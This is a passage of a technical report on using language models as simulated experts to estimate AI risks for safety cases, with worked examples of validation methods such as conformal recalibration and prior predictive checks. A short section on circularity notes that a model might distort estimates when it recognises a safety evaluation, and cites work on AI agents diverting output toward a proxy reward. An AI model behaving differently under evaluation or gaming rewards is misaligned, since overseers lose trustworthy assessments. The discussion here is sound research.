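| Objection | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|
| Each sensor fails on 5% of demands | The system's failure probability is 0.0025, so the claim is false |
| A shared power supply is down on 0.2% of demands | The probability is 0.0021, so the claim is false even though 0.01 is correct |
| The language model repeated a number from the prompt | The elicited figure is not evidence, though the claim may be true |
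| The figure applies to sensors in milder conditions | The claim is unsupported until someone shows that the figure still applies |

More answers from the same model would not resolve any of these objections. The engineer would need sensor test records, an inspection of the power circuits, a new elicitation without the suspect number, and a comparison of operating conditions.

Murray and colleagues suggest that a risk model for an AI system could support a claim such as "all key hazards have been identified and estimated". That claim is open to objection on coverage, because their categories of attacker, target and method produce 560 combinations and the published models cover nine scenarios. They excluded many combinations as unrealistic or duplicates, and anyone making the safety case would have to defend that judgement.

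Jackson and colleagues note that many current risk models may in effect give lower bounds on total risk, while safety assurance needs upper bounds. If nine scenarios had a combined expected loss of $400 million a year, this would not show that the total was below $1 billion, even if every estimate were right.

### Confidence figures for AI safety cases

Several researchers have proposed attaching probabilities to the claims in AI safety cases and combining them into an overall confidence figure. Murray and colleagues cite proposals by Joshua Clymer, Mikita Balesni and their colleagues. They also cite *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Stephen Barrett and colleagues, which used language models with 50 expert profiles. A safety case can therefore use elicited numbers both to estimate risk and to measure confidence in the argument.

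High overall confidence is hard to reach. If a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true and each has a probability of 95%, the probability that all ten are true is only 60%. Reaching 95% overall would require about 99.5% for each claim. If the claims might not be independent, the overall probability could be anywhere from 50% to 95%.

Assuming independence can also make backup arguments look stronger than they are. Suppose two arguments support the same safety claim and each has a 10% chance of being unsound. If they are independent, the chance that both are unsound is 1%. If both rely on the same elicited number, that chance could be close to 10%, just as the failure of a shared power supply can disable two sensors.

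Murray and colleagues argue that their method can still support high-confidence claims because it elicits ranges and carries them through a simulation. But the simulation can't correct ranges that are too narrow, and language models often gave ranges that were too narrow when tested against known answers.

### Legal and standards requirements

New rules are increasing the demand for risk estimates. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on providers of the most advanced models to do risk modelling and risk estimation with "state of the art" methods. It does not define those methods, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on what they are.

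California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires frontier developers to assess catastrophic risks and publish their assessments and safeguards. Jackson and colleagues describe the law's threshold as a risk that could plausibly contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Jackson and colleagues discuss both these rules and simulated experts, but cite no provision that accepts or forbids estimates from a language model. Under the EU Code, a developer who relied on such estimates would presumably have to argue that they were state of the art, which would be difficult without an agreed way to validate them.

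Safety rules often set numerical targets. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, grades safety functions by their probability of failure. For functions that operate only on demand, level 3 covers probabilities from 0.0001 to 0.001 and level 2 covers 0.001 to 0.01. On this measure alone, the two-sensor system would reach level 3 if the sensors were independent but only level 2 with the shared power supply, so a missing arrow in the causal graph could change the result of a formal assessment.

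For human judgement, nuclear analysts have the NRC's *Guidance for Conducting Expert Elicitation in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking Activities* (2024), published by the US nuclear regulator.

### Cost, validity and legitimacy

One practical reason to use simulated experts is that human experts are hard to recruit. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts for its ransomware study, and nine agreed to take part. One risk model can take up to a month of part-time work from people who understand both AI and the field in question. Participants in the workshop described by Jackson and colleagues considered such people necessary for meaningful estimates, but very rare.

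Large human panels are still possible for a few important questions. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* surveyed 46 specialists and 22 generalist forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models reached several hypothetical capabilities. Recruiting a panel that size for each of the thousands of estimates in a set of detailed risk models would be impractical. Lorenz and Fritz add that analysts can reproduce a language-model panel's estimates, which makes them easier to audit.

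Some workshop participants doubted the method because it is new and lacks empirical validation. Many also wanted it tested because experts are scarce. Jackson and colleagues raise a separate concern about legitimacy, since policymakers may distrust a language model's estimate even if it is as accurate as a human's. The research on human panels found that credentials are a poor guide to accuracy, but a human expert can answer questions in a hearing and take responsibility for a judgement.

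### Language models estimating the risks of language models

Jackson and colleagues also warn of circularity when language models estimate the risks of systems built on the same architectures. A model might misjudge what such systems can do, or distort its answer because it recognises a safety evaluation. It might also repeat what people have written about AI risk, in which case its estimate would add little evidence.

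Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, found signs of such repetition. Kauk asked 241 models how likely AI is to cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment, a question taken from a published survey of AI researchers. The models' median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The researchers' median was 5%, but their middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

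About 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and may make people appear to agree when they do not. The typical estimate rose from 7.0% for the cheapest models to 13.2% for the most expensive.

Circularity can also determine the result of a formal model. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) asked language models how strongly an AI agent would value a proxy reward relative to a firm's profits, and used their answers to set parameters in an economic model of agents that divert output towards that reward. With these parameters, feedback between shared risk and diversion had little effect. The paper acknowledges that low diversion in the absence of shared risk was largely an input. If the language models underestimated how much an agent would divert,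 the economic model would have underestimated it too.

In the ransomware comparisons, the language models' estimates fell both above and below those of the human experts, so the evidence so far does not show that language models consistently play down AI risk. Jackson and colleagues call for validating simulated experts and combining their estimates with human oversight, rather than rejecting them because of circularity.

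That oversight has to cover more than the final estimates, because in SaferAI's method language models also write the expert profiles and help rank some benchmark tasks by difficulty. A shared misconception about what AI can do could therefore enter the risk model at several points.

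## Validation before use in a safety case or an automated decision

A risk model can turn elicited probabilities and causal arrows into a precise-looking figure even if those inputs are unreliable, so someone has to test them before a safety case relies on the result. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on how to do this for AI risk models, partly because the usual validation methods assume that many outcomes are already known.

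The table lists eight tests from other fields in a workable order. Each covers part of the problem, and most are established practice in at least one field. The full sequence is a synthesis that no standard prescribes and no study has tested.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| State the quantity and its use | Ambiguous questions, wrong units or conditions | Wrong answers to a clear question | Established in safety engineering |
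| Check for memorisation | Seed answers the model has already seen | Answers it has seen but does not recall on request | Common in research, with no agreed method |
| Score unseen seed questions | Bias and intervals that are too narrow | Errors peculiar to the real question | Established for human experts |
| Recalibrate the intervals | How much wider they need to be | Differences between the seeds and the real question | Established in statistics, new for elicitation |
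| Compare the prior with data | Prior-data conflict | Errors too small for the data to show | Established in Bayesian statistics |
| Test the graph and look for missing causes | Dependences that the graph rules out | Causes that nobody recorded or thought of | Both halves established, rarely combined |
| Find the inputs that change the decision | Numbers that need better evidence | Inputs missing from the model | Established in risk analysis |
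| Repeat after any change | Results that no longer apply | Changes that nobody announces | Established in principle, new for prompts |

### Stating the quantity and its use

*Software for Dependable Systems* (US National Research Council, 2007) argues that a claim of dependability has to be explicit to be useful, because no system is dependable in every respect and under all conditions. An elicited number has to be explicit too, since a failure probability of 0.01 could refer to one demand or to one year of service. If a sensor breaks unnoticed with probability 0.01 a year, it is out of action about 0.5% of the time when a technician inspects it every year, and about 5% of the time when the inspections are ten years apart.

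For the two-sensor protection system, a full statement would be the probability that one sensor fails to signal excess pressure on a single demand, at normal operating temperatures and with yearly inspections. The analyst would use it to decide whether both sensors fail together on fewer than one in 1,000 demands. The analyst should write down the definition and the threshold before eliciting anything, so that nobody can change the threshold to fit the answer. Clear wording would have prevented the threefold misunderstanding about ransom payments in the cyberattack study, though the answer to a clearly worded question can still be wrong.

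### Unseen seed questions

If a language model has memorised the answers to the seed questions, it will look more accurate than it will be on the real question. This does more harm than remembering the published failure rate of the sensor being assessed, which still gives a usable answer, although the analyst would do better to cite the publication. Where the seed questions may have been in the training data, the analyst can ask for the answers without any context, as Lorenz and Fritz did. If the model fails to recall them, that is some evidence that it hasn't memorised them, but not proof, since a different prompt might bring them out.

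The analyst should put each seed question through the same procedure as the real question, with the same prompt, settings, panel and pooling formula, so that the score applies to the whole procedure. Leaving evidence out of some seed questions also shows whether the model uses it.

With 100 unrelated seeds, well-calibrated 95% intervals would miss ten or more true values only about 3% of the time, so ten misses is a reasonable threshold for rejecting the intervals. A model whose intervals cover 80% of the true values would almost always fail this test, but one with 90% coverage would fail only about 55% of the time. Misses above the upper bound should be counted separately, because underestimating a failure probability is the dangerous kind of error.

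Related seeds provide less evidence than the same number of independent seeds. They also undermine the usual practice of setting weights on some seeds and testing them on others chosen at random. If one unexpected event affects the answers to all the seeds, whoever happened to guess it will score well in both halves. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds, such as all those about one region or year, in the same half.

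### Conformal recalibration

All the models that Hobor and colleagues tested would fail the test with 100 seeds by a wide margin. An analyst can still use such a model's estimates by measuring how much too narrow its intervals are and widening them to match. Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, does this without assuming anything about the distribution of the errors or how the model reached its answers.

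For a failure probability, it is best to work with logarithms, because adding a fixed amount to both ends of an interval could push the lower bound below zero. The steps are:

1. Ask the model n seed questions. For each, record its best estimate m and the lower and upper bounds, l and u.
2. Compare the estimate with the true value y, and divide the error by the width of the interval: s = |ln y − ln m| / (ln u − ln l).
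3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
4. For 95% coverage, calculate 0.95 × (n + 1), round it up to a whole number k, and take the kth score. Call it q.
5. Ask the real question and replace the model's interval with one from m × (u/l)^−q to m × (u/l)^q.

Suppose the model gives one seed component a failure probability of 0.01, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.03, and the records show 0.05. The error is a factor of 5 and the interval spans a factor of 10, so the score is ln 5 / ln 10, or 0.70. With 19 seeds, k is 19, so q is the largest score. If q is 1.2 and the model gives the pressure sensor the same estimate and interval, the sensor's recalibrated interval runs from about 0.0006 to 0.16.

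The method works because, if the real question is the same kind of question as the 19 seeds, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. In 19 cases out of 20 its score is not the largest, so it is no larger than q and the interval contains the true value.

The same fact means that 95% coverage requires at least 19 seeds. With 15 seeds, k would be 16, and since there is no sixteenth score, the formula gives an interval of unlimited width. Hobor and colleagues recommend at least 15 calibration questions for each combination of model and subject, but stretching intervals to the largest of 15 scores guarantees only about 94% coverage. The 95% is an average over possible sets of seeds. With 19 seeds, about one set in seven would produce a multiplier with true coverage below 90%, while with 200 seeds that would hardly ever happen.

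Hobor and colleagues used a similar procedure without the logarithms and usually got values of q between 2 and 5. Their formula puts the new bounds q original widths above and below the estimate, so the new intervals were usually 4 to 10 times as wide as the originals, not two to five times as they describe.

Recalibrating a model's intervals improves their coverage more than asking the model for a higher confidence level. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked small models such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku for estimates to the nearest power of ten. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of the true values when the prompt asked for 90% intervals and 64% when it asked for 99% intervals. After conformal recalibration on 500 separate questions, coverage came close to the target for all the models.

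### Targets unlike the seed questions

The argument about ranks requires the seed questions and the real question to be exchangeable, meaning that nobody could tell from the pattern of errors which question was the real one. Seed questions about common valves and pumps may not be exchangeable with a real question about a new type of sensor. Suppose that, on the logarithmic scale, the model's errors relative to its stated widths are twice as large for new sensors as for the seeds. If the errors are normally distributed, the recalibrated 95% intervals will cover only about 67% of the true values for new sensors.

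Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out how much coverage can fall. If the questions are independent and count equally,

loss of coverage ≤ 2 × average distance between each seed and the real question

where the distance runs from 0, when two questions come from the same distribution, to 1, when their distributions do not overlap. With an average distance of 0.1, a nominal 95% interval still has at least 75% coverage. With 0.5, nothing is certain. The bound is reassuring only if the analyst has grounds for believing that the distance is small, and data cannot settle that for a quantity that nobody has observed.

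Giving more weight to the seed questions that most resemble the real question reduces the loss. The analyst must choose the weights before looking at the errors. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives the example of weighting recently gathered data more heavily.

Even when the seeds are suitable, coverage is an average over questions, so a model could meet the overall target with 99% coverage on mechanical parts and 80% on electronics. Hobor and colleagues warn that their corrections may not carry over to subgroups they didn't calibrate. If a risk model is built mostly from electronic parts, the seed questions should be about electronic parts too.

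### Prior predictive checks

If any data exist on the real quantity, the analyst can calculate how probable those data would be if the prior were right. Statisticians call this a prior predictive check. For a Beta(a, b) prior, the probability of k failures in n demands is

C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k demands out of n and B is the beta function, which standard software provides. Adding up the probabilities of every result at least as extreme as the observed one gives a figure that works like a p-value.

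An elicited prior of Beta(2, 198) for a sensor's probability of failure on demand has a mean of 0.01. If the sensor fails in 5 of 100 test demands, there is a prior-data conflict, meaning that the data would be very improbable if the prior were right. Under this prior, the probability of five or more failures is about 1.7%. No failures in 1,000 demands would have a probability of about 2.7%, which would suggest that the prior was too pessimistic.

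Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal such a conflict. It would combine the prior and the five failures into a posterior mean of 0.023, which neither supports well. The analyst should first look for the cause, such as a prior for a different model of sensor, a bad batch or a units error. If the analyst replaces the prior after seeing the failures, the new prior must be checked against fresh data.

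Passing the check can be weak evidence for a prior. A vague prior can pass because it rules out very little. Under Beta(0.2, 19.8), which has the same mean as Beta(2, 198), five or more failures in 100 demands have a probability of about 7%. Small samples can also miss large errors. If the sensor failed on 5% of demands, five times that mean, 100 demands would produce five or more failures only about 56% of the time.

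The data must also come from conditions that match real operation. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) requires each test case to occur with the same probability as in real operation. For example, a sensor that passes 1,000 tests in a warm laboratory may still freeze when installed on an outdoor pipe.

### The graph's independences and missing causes

The two-sensor graph without a shared cause implies that double failures occur on one demand in 10,000. An engineer can test this by counting them:

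| Joint demands | Expected double failures if independent | Expected with the shared power supply | Chance of two or more if independent | Chance of two or more with the shared supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.2 | Under 0.01% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 3,000 | 0.3 | 6.2 | 4% | 98% |

Two or more double failures in 3,000 demands would be good evidence against the graph, but seeing none in 100 demands would not be evidence for it. The test can detect an unrecorded common cause, because such a cause creates an unexpected dependence between the sensors. It cannot identify the cause or determine the direction of arrows that differ between Markov-equivalent graphs. In a large graph, some tests will fail by chance even if the graph is correct. If a correct graph implies 100 independences and the analyst tests each at the 5% level, about five will appear to fail.

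For rare hazards, people have to do most of the validation. Reviewers can go through everything that two components share, such as power, location, software and maintenance staff. They should make their own lists before seeing the language model's graph, because people are less likely to add to a diagram that looks complete.

Comparing independent lists gives a rough estimate of how many causes are still missing. Suppose one reviewer finds eight causes and another finds six, with four on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the first reviewer's causes. If the second reviewer also found half of all the causes, there are about 12. The two lists together contain ten, so about two are missing. The estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same causes, as when both hospital teams left out missed doses.

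### The inputs that change the decision

A sensitivity analysis varies each input and records what happens to the result. In a safety case, it helps to look for the value at which the decision changes. Suppose the probability that both sensors fail must stay below 0.001. Each sensor fails on 1% of demands, and a common cause disables both with probability c. The sensors otherwise fail independently, so

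probability that both fail = c + (0.01 − c)² / (1 − c)

This reaches 0.001 when c is about 0.0009, so the system fails the requirement if a common cause accounts for only 9% of each sensor's failures. Without a common cause, each sensor's failure probability could rise to about 0.032 before the decision changed. An analyst with limited time should therefore investigate the common cause first.

Varying one input at a time can make a result look more robust than it is. For example, if each sensor failed on 2% of demands, the limit for c would drop from 0.0009 to about 0.0006.

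This analysis also shows which elicited numbers the analyst can replace. The recalibrated interval for a single sensor's failure probability reached 0.16. At that value, even independent sensors would both fail on 2.6% of demands, so the elicited estimate alone cannot support the claim. But 94 tests of a sensor without a failure would show with 95% confidence that its failure probability is below 0.032. Those tests are probably easier to arrange than a good set of seed questions. Showing directly that double failures are rare enough would take about 3,000 joint demands without one, so inspecting the circuits is a better way to assess the common cause.

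Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe saw promise in sensitivity analysis and in testing whether the variables' relative importance stays stable. The second test uses Shapley values, which divide a change in the result among the inputs that caused it. Each input's share is its average contribution over every order in which the inputs could change. If the sensors' failure probability rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and the common-cause probability c rises from 0 to 0.0009, the probability of a double failure rises by about 0.00117. The Shapley values are about 0.00029 for the sensors and 0.00087 for the common cause.

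The analyst then elicits the inputs again, with another model or prompt, and repeats the calculation. If the common cause still matters most, the conclusion about priorities does not depend on one set of answers. Jackson and colleagues add that such stability does not guarantee an accurate model. For example, a graph that omits the power supply could still rank everything else the same way each time.

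### Partial validation by trials

The workshop's other main proposal was to test parts of a risk model with randomised trials, even when the whole model can't be tested. Developers already run experiments that measure how much an AI model helps novice hackers complete a challenge. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the risk model's estimates before adding them to the risk model. Once the risk model includes the results, its estimates will match them, so the comparison would no longer test it.

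Suppose a risk model assumes that AI raises novices' chance of success from 25% to 40%. A trial with 100 people in each group would measure the difference to within about ±13 percentage points. That is precise enough to reveal a badly wrong estimate, but not to confirm a roughly correct one. The trial also wouldn't measure how many people would attempt a real attack, and language-model and human panels disagreed most on quantities of that kind.

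### Repetition after a change

A test result applies to one model, one prompt and one group of settings. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effect of changing only the settings. They used conformal prediction with eight small language models to produce sets of possible answers to multiple-choice questions, aiming for 90% coverage, and then varied the temperature and the quantization, which stores a model's parameters less precisely to save memory.

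On one difficult test, coverage was 90.2% when calibration and use had the same settings. When the settings differed, coverage averaged 63.9% and fell as low as 50.8%. On other tests it fell less, and in some cases it rose. The method relied on the models' internal probabilities for each option, so the effect on stated intervals may be different. Still, an analyst has no reason to assume that a correction will work after the settings change, let alone with a new model. Doula and Mühlhäuser propose, as one remedy, calibrating separately under every setting that might occur and applying the most cautious correction to all of them.

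Analysts should record the exact model version and rerun some of the seed questions regularly, in case the provider changes something without notice. They should also keep the seed questions private, or a later model may learn the answers in training.

Estimates can become outdated when the world changes, as well as when the model changes. Jackson and colleagues recommend a register that links each parameter to its assumptions, evidence and level of confidence, so that people can easily find the parameters affected by new information. Workshop participants did not agree on how often to update a risk model, but they generally preferred to update it after important events, such as a new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI model, rather than only on fixed dates.

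### Limits for rare events

For very small probabilities, even a perfect score on the seed questions is weak evidence. Showing with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 failure-free demands. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that this is confidence only in the classical sense, meaning that a system with a worse failure rate would have had at most a 5% chance of passing every test. By the same arithmetic, if 200 yes/no seed questions asked about unlikely events and none of those events happened, that would show only that such events occur less than about 1.5% of the time.

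An elicited prior can hide this gap. Beta(1, 30,000) assigns 95% probability to a failure rate below one in 10,000 before anyone has run a test. Its effective sample size is about 30,000, so an analyst who accepts it gives the language model's answer the same weight as 30,000 failure-free demands. A set of 100 or 200 seed questions could not justify that much weight.

Seed questions about recorded low rates are more useful. A manufacturer with millions of hours of operating records might know that a certain relay fails once in 50,000 demands, and the analyst could compare the language model's estimate with that rate. This tests whether the model can estimate small rates for common, well-documented parts. A new design with no operating history may be too different for the result to carry over.

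Conservative Bayesian inference uses only a few statements that the assessor commits to, such as a 90% probability that the failure rate is below some value, instead of the whole elicited distribution. It then finds the prior that agrees with those statements but gives the safety claim the least support. One set of examples in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) required about 47,000, 49,000 and 52,000 failure-free demands.

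Doubt about the argument also limits how low a failure probability a safety case can support. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails on fewer than one in 100,000 demands and has no opinion about the remaining 1%. In the worst case, that 1% represents a system that fails every time, so the overall failure probability could be as high as about 0.01. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect expert judgement to remain part of safety cases and for this reason call for a formal treatment of confidence.

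These limits predate language models. *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) warned that requirements for the most critical software are often near or beyond the limit of what engineers can achieve or demonstrate. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its strictest safety level, but notes that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way.

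### Quantities without a known answer

Lorenz and Fritz argue that their tests can expose an unreliable method, even though nobody can observe the true probability of a catastrophe and check an estimate against it. They accept that the tests cannot give final proof, and note that the same is true of human expert elicitation. Jackson and colleagues add that a risk model is meant to support reasonable decisions under uncertainty, not to predict the future perfectly.

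Passing a test is stronger evidence that an elicitation procedure is sound when an unsound procedure would probably fail. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that a procedure is sound, and that a sound procedure would pass 95% of the time. A pass raises the 50% to about 70% if an unsound procedure would pass 40% of the time, and to about 90% if it would pass 10% of the time. Proxy questions that a simple rule can answer are therefore poor evidence, even when the model gets them all right.

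The sceptics are right that tests cannot establish that the probability of a rare event is below one in 10,000 if the final figure rests on an elicited number with no relevant data. But tests can reject bad inputs, show which parts of the figure have support, and point to a design change that makes the doubtful number unnecessary. For example, if the engineers give each sensor its own power supply, the safety case no longer depends on an estimate of how often a shared supply fails.

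### Demands for different uses

Jackson and colleagues argue that whether a risk model is good enough can depend on its purpose. A rough or directional estimate may be enough for setting priorities, for example, but not for enforcing a threshold. The table lists specific requirements based on that principle, which are a proposal and not established practice.

| Use | Tests to complete first | Form of the result |
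|---|---|---|
| Exploring hazards | A clear question, and an expert search for missing causes | A list of causes to investigate |
| Ranking mitigations | Also seed questions, recalibration, a comparison with any data and sensitivity analysis | An order that survives plausible changes to the inputs and the graph |
| Meeting a threshold | All eight, with data or an inspection for every input that could change the decision, and an independent review | An upper bound on the risk |
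| Acting without human review | All of these, plus a trial run and continuous monitoring | A rule with limits and a safe default |

When people are only exploring hazards, a false suggestion wastes some time, and a good one may reveal a cause that nobody had considered. The main danger is treating the language model's list as complete.

A large error in an elicited probability may not change which design option ranks best. Suppose the engineers in the two-sensor example can either give each sensor its own power supply or halve the rate at which the sensors fail for other reasons. If the elicited probability that the shared supply is down on a given demand is 0.002, separate supplies cut the probability of a double failure from about 0.0021 to 0.0001, while better sensors cut it only to about 0.0020. Separate supplies remain the better choice unless the shared one fails on fewer than about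 0.00008 of demands, so the elicited figure could be about 25 times too high without changing the ranking. Similarly, Jackson and colleagues point out that risk models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the same intervention first.

The threshold of 0.001 leaves much less room for error, because the decision changes at a common-cause probability of 0.0009. Anyone making such a claim has an interest in the result, so an independent reviewer should repeat the tests with their own seed questions. Workshop participants warned against letting an organisation audit a model developer's work after providing services to that developer.

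An automated decision needs further safeguards because nobody would notice an absurd result, and one wrong number can affect every site that uses the system. Suppose a controller keeps a machine running as long as the calculated risk stays below a limit. At first, the controller should only recommend whether to keep the machine running, and a person should check each recommendation. About 300 consecutive correct recommendations would show with 95% confidence that it is wrong less than 1% of the time, provided the cases are typical of later use. Rare emergencies will seldom appear among these cases, so they need separate tests.

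The controller should also use fixed, validated numbers, because a new probability elicited from a language model before each decision would be untested. The controller should shut the machine down or hand the decision to a person when conditions fall outside the range that the seed questions and test data covered.

Automation can also make its own errors harder to detect. If the controller shuts the machine down whenever the estimated risk is high, nobody learns whether the sensors would have failed, and the records increasingly consist of cases rated low-risk. Bench-testing the sensors after a random sample of shutdowns would supply some of the missing evidence.
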